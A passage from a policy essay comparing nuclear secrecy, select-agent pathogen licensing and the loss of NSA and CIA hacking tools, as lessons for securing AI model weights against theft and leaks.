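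The owners of SILEX did not object to its classification, which an Energy Department official called "non-adversarial". They had commercial reasons to cooperate, since no one can enrich uranium in the United States without government approval. Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* describes a cooperation agreement that the American and Australian governments signed in 2000 to allow deployment in America, a year before both classified the process. Silex stayed in business and now owns 51 per cent of Global Laser Enrichment, which holds the exclusive licence to use the process for uranium. In late 2026 the NRC (2026) licensed Global Laser Enrichment's plant in Kentucky after a 16-month review.

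A private company can therefore own a state secret and still hope to make money from it. The plant's customers will buy uranium without seeing the lasers, much as an AI company's customers buy answers without seeing the weights. But a quarter of a century after classification, no commercial plant is using the process. In 2012 Global Laser Enrichment got a licence for an earlier plant in North Carolina, but never built it. It is unclear how much of the delay secrecy caused, because enrichment is difficult and needs a licence anyway. A frontier developer replaces its best model every few months, so even a small part of that delay would be ruinous. It also has a large business to lose, whereas Silex was still hoping to build one.

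### How well the secrets held

Physicists began nuclear secrecy before the government took any interest in it. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, started asking colleagues to hold back results on uranium fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. This first attempt failed, largely because he could not reach an understanding with Frédéric Joliot's team in France. When scientists raised the subject with officials in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves and said the government would do nothing. By June, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reviewing American papers on fission before journals printed them. Authors could later publish with the original date, so they did not lose credit.

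One of the papers they held back showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone differently if its scientists had seen the American result. That seems plausible, although no one can know. Holding back papers also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

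Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had cleared for secret work, did far more damage. In 1944 he joined the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and in June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Because he had a clearance and needed the information for his job, a rule against telling outsiders could deter him only through the threat of punishment. In 1947, with the new Act in force, he attended a conference in Washington on which atomic secrets to release. He confessed in 1950.

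The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Fuchs handed over the description. It needed that time to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it only a year or two.

Publishers mostly did as the government asked. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

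In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* refused to withhold an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the explanation from interviews and public sources. The government sued, arguing that bringing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous even if each was already public. A federal judge in Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction, which banned publication while the case continued. Then a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case.

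The case set no precedent because a district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, the ban was only temporary, and the appeal became moot before a higher court could decide it. No court has settled whether the government can impose secrecy on an idea that a private citizen works out alone. This was also the only time the government had sued a private party for refusing to comply with the rules on Restricted Data, according to Quist, so the regime has relied for most of its history on people agreeing to keep quiet.

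### Whether a similar law for AI would survive in court

Mark and Scher, who favour legal limits on dangerous AI, examine in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) whether American courts would accept them. The main obstacle is the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. They argue that it probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not the weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that no one reads.

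Much of their argument rests on a case about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish the code. A district court held in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it happens.

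The panel stressed that its ruling did not cover all software. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and read the panel as denying it protection. That reading is probably too strong, since the holding concerned source code as cryptographers use it. The case is also weak authority for either side, because the appeals court withdrew the decision to rehear it, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Other courts have since held that source code is speech but have often upheld limits aimed at what the code does.

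A model is harder to fit into this distinction than an encryption program, because its function is to produce language. Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics could call the function and the language inseparable. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study how the models work, which looks a lot like the academic exchange that the courts protected in Bernstein's case. I would be surprised if courts denied weights protection in every setting.

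This constitutional problem hardly matters for preventing theft, though. A company that keeps its weights secret isn't trying to publish them, so a law requiring it to guard them well wouldn't restrict anyone's speech. The problem arises with laws against releasing open-weight models or publishing research.

Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unlawful. The government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. That test comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher doubt that the dangers of AI have been demonstrated as clearly as those of hydrogen bombs had been when the judge ruled in the *Progressive* case. They expect a licensing scheme for releasing models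 to do better in court, if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to appeal to the courts. Either policy would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to give agencies clear authority for decisions of great economic and political importance.

The existing law may already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that if users can extract nuclear weapon information from a model's weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. If the model is closed, the developer can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. No court has tested this. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that governments should rely on restricting information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources. If anyone with a good enough model can do the same, governments may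 do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

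In this case, private companies had produced information that the government badly wanted to control, but the Atomic Energy Act didn't cover it. Secrecy News identifies one other law that can restrict private information, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. That law works through patent applications, so a company that wants to keep a discovery quiet can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

The government seems to have relied on voluntary cooperation. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that private talks had gone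 on since the summer and also involved Google, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA has since disputed these accounts, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Most of the details come from unnamed sources, so it is hard to know how firm the request was.

As in 1940, the people who made the discoveries voluntarily kept them quiet, apparently for months. But two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too, and the companies noted that there are laboratories outside the United States. The arrangement is also less open than the law on nuclear secrets. When the Energy Department classified SILEX, the Secretary had to decide in writing and the department had to publish a notice. VandeHei compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased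 models to "a secret regulatory regime". Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that the agency's legal authority to restrict such research is unclear.

Formal rules may follow. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for some cryptography research, limits on what commercial AI users can do, and early access for itself to important findings. Castro objects that such limits would stop defenders from finding weaknesses that attackers will find anyway. He also recalls that the NSA once secretly influenced a public standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that officials later withdrew the standard. This seems a serious objection to giving the NSA early access, because an agency that breaks foreign codes has reasons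 to keep some weaknesses secret.

Keeping such a finding secret also depends on guarding the model's weights, because a thief who stole the model that found a weakness could use it to search for that weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

### Applying nuclear secrecy to weights

Leaks of nuclear design secrets did not have to lead to new weapons, because building a bomb takes more than a design. The principles of the hydrogen bomb have been public since 1979, yet as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has built a nuclear weapon of any kind. The main reason is probably that plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce.

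A weight file has no such second barrier, because it is the working capability. A thief still needs chips, but companies sell and rent those for many ordinary purposes. The Soviet Union needed four years to turn Fuchs's description into an explosion, whereas a state that stole a model's weights could probably be using them within days. One leak like Fuchs's in a decade was damaging enough for bomb designs, and a secrecy regime that allowed the same for weights would be close to useless.

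Training methods are more like bomb designs, since a rival who learns them still needs chips, engineers and months of work. Restricted Data might therefore suit them better than it suits weights. But researchers also write papers about these methods, so the First Amendment objection is strongest for them.

A law that made model weights secret from the start would also have to define which models it covers. Nuclear weapons are a fairly narrow subject, but a law covering all model weights would include small models that students train for homework. The law would have to pick out dangerous models, and developers can't test what a model can do until they have at least partly trained it. Congress could use the amount of computing power used in training as a rough substitute, and let officials declassify models that turn out to be harmless. Restricted Data stays secret until someone declassifies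 it, but secrecy for weights would need an expiry date because a model may lose its advantage within a year.

Access permits are more promising. They leave the secret in private hands, limit it to cleared people, and let the government inspect regularly and reconsider every two years. The harsher terms for enrichment would be a mistake for AI. Companies would fight any duty to license their trade secrets to competitors, and detailed quarterly reports would be one more thing for spies to steal.

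An American law would do little about models that foreign developers train and publish. The United States needed Australia's cooperation to keep SILEX secret, and even at home its ban on *The Progressive* failed once another newspaper published similar information. A secrecy law can stop a law-abiding owner from publishing and can punish a leaker afterwards, but it would do little to deter spies, who are already breaking the law. Its main use against theft would be the duties that come with the label, such as clearances and secure rooms, and Congress could impose those on AI companies without declaring the weights a state secret.

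## Dangerous pathogens: licensed laboratories for material that can be regrown

American law already imposes such duties on the universities, companies and public bodies that hold the most dangerous viruses and bacteria. They must register with the government, admit inspectors and let the FBI check their staff, but most of their research stays public.

Of the things governments guard, pathogens are the closest physical match to model weights. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become a billion in fifteen hours, so a thief needs only a trace, and the tube it came from looks as full as before. Anthrax spores and freeze-dried viruses can also survive for decades. Similar kinds of organisation hold pathogens and model weights. Of the 230 organisations registered in 2024 with the Federal Select Agent Program, which administers the American rules, 36 per cent were academic, 17 per cent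 were commercial and only 13 per cent were part of the federal government.

The main difference is that a copied file works at once, while a thief has to keep a stolen pathogen alive, grow it and spread it. *Pathogen Security* mentions the failed anthrax attack by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1993. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it sprayed a vaccine strain and apparently made no one seriously ill.

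### From mail-order plague to a federal licence

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection in Maryland. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud in how he ordered them. Congress passed the first controls the following year. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* attributes them to concern about how easily people could obtain such organisms. The controls mainly covered transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax could keep it without telling anyone as long as it never sent it anywhere. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress regulated possession as well.

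The rules apply to roughly 60 select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law allows only registered laboratories to hold. The health department lists those that threaten people, the agriculture department lists those that threaten animals or crops, and both must review their lists every two years. In January 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, removed three species of *Brucella*, which people mostly catch from livestock, although they had been among the most widely registered agents.

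The CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created Tier 1, a group with stricter rules for the agents that could do most harm if misused. It includes anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola, and about half of registered organisations hold at least one Tier 1 agent.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) has separate sections for each duty, and a laboratory meets them in roughly this order:

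1. It registers, naming the agents, the rooms and the work it plans, and appoints a "responsible official" with the authority to make colleagues comply.
2. Everyone who will have access gives fingerprints to the FBI, which looks for anything on a list of legal bars, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. Approval lasts three years at most.
3. It writes a security plan. For Tier 1 agents, it must also judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, keep watching afterwards, and put three barriers between the agent and the public.
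4. It records what it holds, where, and who has handled it.
5. Before sending an agent elsewhere, it obtains federal approval, and the recipient must also have registered.
6. It admits inspectors, who can come unannounced.
7. It reports any theft, loss or release immediately.

For Tier 1 agents, police or guards must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers would delay an intruder for longer. Nuclear sites also rely on barriers to delay intruders until guards can respond, but they plan for a much stronger attacker.

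Inventories for living agents also differ from the material accounting used for plutonium. Laboratories measure toxins by weight, but for anything that grows they count the containers in long-term storage, because the amount inside hardly matters. This count will reveal a missing tube, but not the removal of a few cells from a tube that was returned to the freezer.

This makes the programme's good record harder to interpret. In 2024 it carried out 196 inspections and received no reports of theft. Of the nine losses reported, eight turned out to be record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. The programme also received 273 reports of possible releases, none of which made anyone ill. The laboratories do seem to report small problems, which is encouraging. But the easiest way to steal a pathogen leaves no sign, so a theft could have happened without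 anyone noticing and reporting it.

The FBI checks have a similar limit, because they search official records, which can show a conviction but are unlikely to reveal a grievance. There were 8,902 active approvals in 2024, and the programme refused 18 people.

### Biosafety levels and what AI companies took from them

Laboratories also follow biosafety levels, which outsiders often take for a measure of security. Biosafety means protecting people from accidents with a pathogen, while biosecurity means protecting the pathogen from thieves. The levels describe containment:

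| Biosafety level | Typical organism | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand washing |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Cabinets for work that could splash or create a mist |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis | Air flows inwards, and all open work takes place in cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Ebola | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets |

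High containment makes theft somewhat harder, but an authorized, trained worker can get round it. Some organisms also need much more containment than security against theft, or the reverse. The tuberculosis bacterium is dangerous to handle but isn't a select agent. Newcastle disease virus is a select agent because it kills poultry, though it rarely does more to people than inflame their eyes.

The two also have separate reporting rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gives institutions 30 days to report most significant accidents but requires them to report even a possible exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 immediately. These rules cover only work with engineered or synthetic genetic material, though NIH (2026) proposed in August 2026 to extend them to natural pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety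 and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that, outside the select agent rules, no general federal law on either subject carries enforceable penalties.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on the biological ones. A more capable model would need stricter precautions, much as a deadlier virus does. The levels combined limits on what users can get from a model with security for its weights. "Level 3" now has three different meanings. In biology the level depends on the organism and the experiment, at Anthropic it depended on what the model could do, and in RAND's scale it depends on which attackers the defences should stop.

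### Two freezers for smallpox

Smallpox has the tightest controls of any pathogen. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A year later Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox after working one floor above a laboratory that studied it. About 75 laboratories had held the virus in the mid-1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) pressed them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and by 1984 only two authorised collections were left, at the CDC in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to the Vector laboratory in Siberia in 1994. WHO teams inspect both sites every two years, and a WHO committee must approve any research with the live virus.

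Cutting the number of sites holding smallpox from 75 to two removed most of the places where a thief or an accident could have released the virus. This was possible because almost no one needed smallpox any more. But the inspectors see only what each country declares. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had been producing smallpox by the ton while it supported the WHO's campaign to confine it.

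### An insider, a forgotten box and a faulty sterilising process

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He had worked at the institute for two decades and had helped investigators analyse the spores. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

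The case rested partly on genetics. Some of the spores in the letters had rare mutations, and the FBI compared them with more than a thousand samples of the same strain from laboratories in several countries. Eight samples had all of these mutations, and all eight traced back to one flask in Ivins's care. Investigators thought he had grown the attack spores from a little of its contents, so measuring the flask would not have exposed him. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from, and some of his colleagues have never accepted that he was guilty.

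If the FBI was right, a scientist with a security clearance at a military laboratory carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history. He often worked in the laboratory alone at night in the weeks before the anthrax letters were mailed. A panel of psychiatrists later found that his medical records contained ample reason to keep him away from anthrax, and that the Army could have obtained them. The suitability checks for Tier 1 agents are largely a response to this case.

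Laboratories have also lost track of what they own. In 2009 Ivins's old institute stopped most of its work to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were missing from its database. In July 2014 government scientists clearing out a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, found a cardboard box containing six sealed vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. The virus in two of them was still alive. The vials were a third smallpox collection, outside the WHO's arrangement, that had gone unnoticed for decades. The CDC has counted at least 100 discoveries of select agents at unregistered sites since 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, and inspectors who check freezers against a register won't find stocks at sites like these.

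Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, treated anthrax spores with radiation to kill them, then sent them to other laboratories for testing detectors. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew bacteria from a supposedly dead sample. The Government Accountability Office later counted 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. The radiation dose had been too low for such dense samples, and staff tested only a small part of each batch for survivors. No one is known to have fallen ill. But because everyone believed the spores were dead, no one had applied the rules on registration, vetting or transfer to them.

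### The cost to research

The scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that controls on pathogens could delay work on vaccines and treatments and so leave the country more exposed, according to *Pathogen Security*. Individual agencies also added their own requirements. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* cites the Defense Department's stricter security directive as an example.

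*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) looks for harm to research by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. It tracks how many papers appeared each year, who wrote them, and which institutions worked together. As a control, it uses papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules don't cover.

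Both fields grew, contrary to the fears. The numbers of papers and authors rose, new authors kept arriving, and American institutions collaborated more with each other. Collaboration with foreign scientists also grew in Ebola research, but it shrank in one part of anthrax research. Authors also left the two regulated fields at a higher rate than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. The largest effect was that each paper on anthrax or Ebola now required about two to five times as much research funding.

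The study cannshow how much of that increase came from the rules. The government sharply increased biodefence funding after 2001, and a field that suddenly gets several times its old budget will usually produce less per dollar, especially if it has to build laboratories first. Some of the money also went into products that don't lead to papers. So the rules may have had a much smaller effect than the headline figure suggests, and the funding that came with them probably explains why the fields grew at all.

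### When the sequence is enough

All these controls assume that someone who wants a pathogen has to get it from someone who has it. That stopped being strictly true in 2002, when Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook University in New York made live poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, using DNA it had ordered from a company.

In 2005 American scientists did the same for the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed perhaps 50 million people and no longer existed. Jeffery Taubenberger's group had pieced together its genome from preserved tissue and from a victim buried in Alaskan permafrost, and a team at the CDC rebuilt the virus. The government put the virus on the select agent list, but its sequence was already in a public database, where it remains.

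David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta later rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seemed to have died out in nature, from DNA fragments that cost about $100,000. They published the work in 2018. Horsepox isn't known to threaten people, and they were trying to develop a better smallpox vaccine. But the smallpox genome is also public and only a little shorter, so many biosecurity experts saw the experiment as evidence that guarding the two official stocks of smallpox would not contain it forever. Making such a virus still takes a skilled laboratory, so it is much harder than downloading a file.

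Governments have found it very hard to hold back the information itself. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details others would need to repeat the work, and flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments. But there was no legal way to share the missing details only with the scientists and health officials who needed them, because the work was not classified and anything the government held might be released under freedom of information law. A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The next month the board voted to support publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's, and both appeared in full.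 Meanwhile, the Dutch government had required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad.

Controls are more promising at the company that makes the DNA. In gene synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how screening went from voluntary government guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under President Biden. Screening covers DNA that the select agent rules miss, because those rules apply to synthetic DNA only if it makes up a whole viral genome or encodes a listed toxin, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

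### American policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that cancelled much of this and promised something stricter. It gave officials 90 days to replace the screening framework and 120 days to replace the policy on risky experiments, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. They missed the first deadline by 15 months and the second by more than ten months. While the replacement was pending, some research that the NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous stayed suspended.

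The policy on experiments, issued in July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists the seven outcomes that can put a study in that class. They include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines, and recreating one that has died out. The study must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Scientists and their institutions have to attest that their work doesn't qualify, and a single independent board reviews doubtful cases for every agency.

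Earlier policies relied on a list of pathogens, whereas this one depends on what an experiment might lead to. A list misses new pathogens, but a scientist can tell whether an organism is on it. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules think the new wording is vague enough to cause confusion.

The screening policy followed on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how it works. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least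 eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The biggest change is that suppliers can no longer just vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems, including with mock attacks. Since August 2025 it has already offered suppliers a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and the rest aren't scored.

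As of early December 2026, the policy mostly doesn't apply yet, since it takes full effect only in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and a later president could withdraw it. Wang's Chinese-language report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) relays further doubts from American biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that buyers could evade screening by dividing an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many benchtop machines are already in use and that pathogens can be altered without synthesis from scratch. NIST may also not get enough money for the work.

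The horsepox project, which a private company funded at a Canadian university, would have fallen outside both new policies. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to all suppliers that sell in the American market. Major American synthesis companies support such legislation, partly because firms that screen carefully now lose business to those that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that under such a law, foreign suppliers who want American customers would adopt the same standards without a treaty.

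### Which pathogen rules would work for weights

Licensing the holder is the most useful method to copy. Congress could require any company with weights above some level of danger to register, name a responsible official and accept inspections. The select agent programme does this for 230 organisations, and there are far fewer frontier developers. The penalty in the new DNA policy, losing federal grants, is a strong incentive for universities but would not work on AI companies, which raise their money privately. A licence for weights would therefore need a law with its own penalties.

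Congress could copy either approach to pathogens when it defines which weights the law covers. A list of named models that officials review every two years would be out of date within months. A rule based on what a model might help someone do would last longer, but it would have the same vagueness that biologists now complain about. A rule tied to specified tests, which officials could update without a new law, may be the best compromise.

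Requiring approval for transfers would suit model weights well. Developers often keep copies in other companies' data centres, and the law could require those companies to hold a licence before they receive any. Developers could also be required to report losses to the government. If the reports were confidential, companies would have less commercial reason to hide a theft, and the government could still publish yearly totals like those the select agent programme sends to Congress. The requirement should cover suspected break-ins as well as confirmed thefts.

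Government vetting would give AI companies a check against the FBI's files, which private employers have no right to search. It would cost little, at least if it covered only staff with direct access to weights, but judging by the 18 refusals, it would probably catch few people. The Ivins case is a reason to put more effort into continuing supervision and two-person control. The law on select agents also bars most citizens of countries that the United States calls sponsors of terrorism, a short list that doesn't include China. If Congress applied a similar bar to AI and extended it to citizens of the countries most likely to steal weights, it would shut out a large share of the field's researchers.

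A developer can limit only some copies of its weights to a few sites. Two sites are enough for smallpox because it has no customers to serve, whereas a popular AI model usually has to run in several data centres. A developer could still confine backups and unreleased models to one or two well-guarded places, and track down old copies as carefully as it guards new ones. The box in Bethesda had been safe from thieves mainly because no one knew it was there. Being forgotten would give a file on a network little protection, because attackers can search the network.

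Inventories by quantity are as useless for weights as they are for bacteria, but a developer could keep a register of authorised copies and mark each one so that a stolen file could be traced to its source. In the anthrax investigation, the FBI could trace the spores because the contents of one flask differed slightly from those of all the others. A developer could create such differences on purpose by changing a few unimportant digits in each authorised copy. A thief could blur the mark by training the model further, and the mark would not get the weights back, but it might deter an insider who expected to remain anonymous.

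Checks on who rents large numbers of AI chips would be roughly similar to synthesis screening, though they would hinder criminals more than states. Rules on who may hold a model can't secure one whose developer has published its weights, just as locking up samples of a virus can't stop people from synthesizing it from a sequence posted online.

The cost would depend on how many people the rules applied to. If security made all of a developer's research two to five times as expensive, the developer would fall behind its rivals and fight the rules or move abroad. Biologists could not avoid most of the burden, because they have to handle the organism to study it. Few AI researchers need the weight file, so a licence could impose strict rules on the weights without affecting most of the staff.

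## Cyber weapons: how intelligence agencies lost their own tools

Exploits are the closest match to model weights among the things governments guard. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. A thief can copy one in moments without removing the original, and a buyer can use the copy the same day, without having to grow more of it, as with a pathogen, or obtain plutonium, as with a nuclear weapon design. The NSA, the CIA and a leading contractor have all lost some of their most valuable exploits in the past decade or so, even though agencies that break into other people's networks should be unusually good at defending their own.

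The best exploits rely on a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Once the maker finds out, it can issue a patch, an update that closes the flaw, and the exploit stops working on every machine that installs it. Using an exploit risks exposing it, because the target may notice the attack and study the code. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, and thought the group might have rebuilt them from an attack it had observed. Model weights are easier to protect in this respect, because a developer can use a model to answer millions of questions without giving anyone the file.

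### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some hacking tools online and offered to auction more. Outside experts soon concluded that the tools came from the NSA. On 8 January 2017 the group published a list of Windows tools it still held, with names but no code. Microsoft cancelled its February security update, and on 14 March it patched the flaws used by four of the listed exploits, including one called EternalBlue. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) notes that Microsoft usually credits whoever reports a flaw but credited no one for these. On 14 April the group published the exploits themselves.

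The NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft because it feared that someone would use the exploit in a large attack, according to a *Washington Post* account relayed in International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Security experts told Fortune (2017) that this was responsible behaviour. The blog emptywheel (2017) was more critical, arguing on the day of the release that the NSA had had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft since the January list, and that the group had been threatening a leak since August. The March patch answers much of that complaint, but the NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before it told Microsoft, which is harder to defend. International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former NSA employee's remark in the *Post* that if a target turned the exploit against the United States, "the entire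 Department of Defense would be vulnerable".

On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry began spreading round the world using EternalBlue. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. WannaCry hit more than 300,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Most of the victims had not installed the patch. Marcus Hutchins, a young British researcher, halted the first wave within hours by registering a web address that the program checked, though he did not know this would stop it. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

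Six weeks after WannaCry, in June, a program called NotPetya used EternalBlue again and caused more damage. Derek Manky of the security company Fortinet had told Fortune that WannaCry was "probably a high-water mark" for the leaked tools. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, started in Ukraine and spread to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. A former White House adviser put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya had other ways of spreading too, so one unpatched machine could expose a network of patched ones.

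No one has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so it is hard to say which of the NSA's defences failed. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades. He later received nine years in prison, but prosecutors never accused him of passing any of it to anyone.

### Vault 7

The failures at the CIA are much better documented. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing material about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. In the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which became partly public through a court case, the agency's investigators called it "the largest data loss in CIA history". They found that on the network where developers built the tools:

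- users shared administrator passwords
- nothing effective stopped anyone from copying files to a portable drive
- most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments, which are subdivisions of secret information open only to named people who need it
- old data stayed available to users indefinitely
- no one monitored what users did

This network had passed its official certification and met every CIA requirement of the time. The agency monitored its main office network well, but for years it let specialist teams run their own systems outside those rules so they could work faster. No single officer had the power to secure all the systems. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

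The thief was Joshua Schulte, one of the developers. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. He restored his own administrator rights over a project he had lost. Managers noticed, warned him, and removed all the developers' administrator rights. But he had secretly kept one administrator session open, and on 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used it to copy the entire archive of tools from the backups. He deleted hundreds of log files and sent the archive to WikiLeaks from home. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for this and other crimes, including possession of child abuse images. Prosecutors said the leak had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars.

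The CIA learned of the theft more than ten months after it happened, when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Investigators could not tell how much Schulte had taken, and estimated between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. For an AI model of two terabytes, that range runs from about a tenth of the model to 17 full copies.

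The folder that held the finished versions of all the tools seems to have stayed safe. The task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got it, because the folder was better protected and WikiLeaks had published older code when the folder held newer, more usable versions. The folder also contained several terabytes, which made it harder to take out. This is rare evidence that size protects a file, but it isn't strong, because if the estimate that 34 terabytes were stolen is right, several terabytes were no great obstacle.

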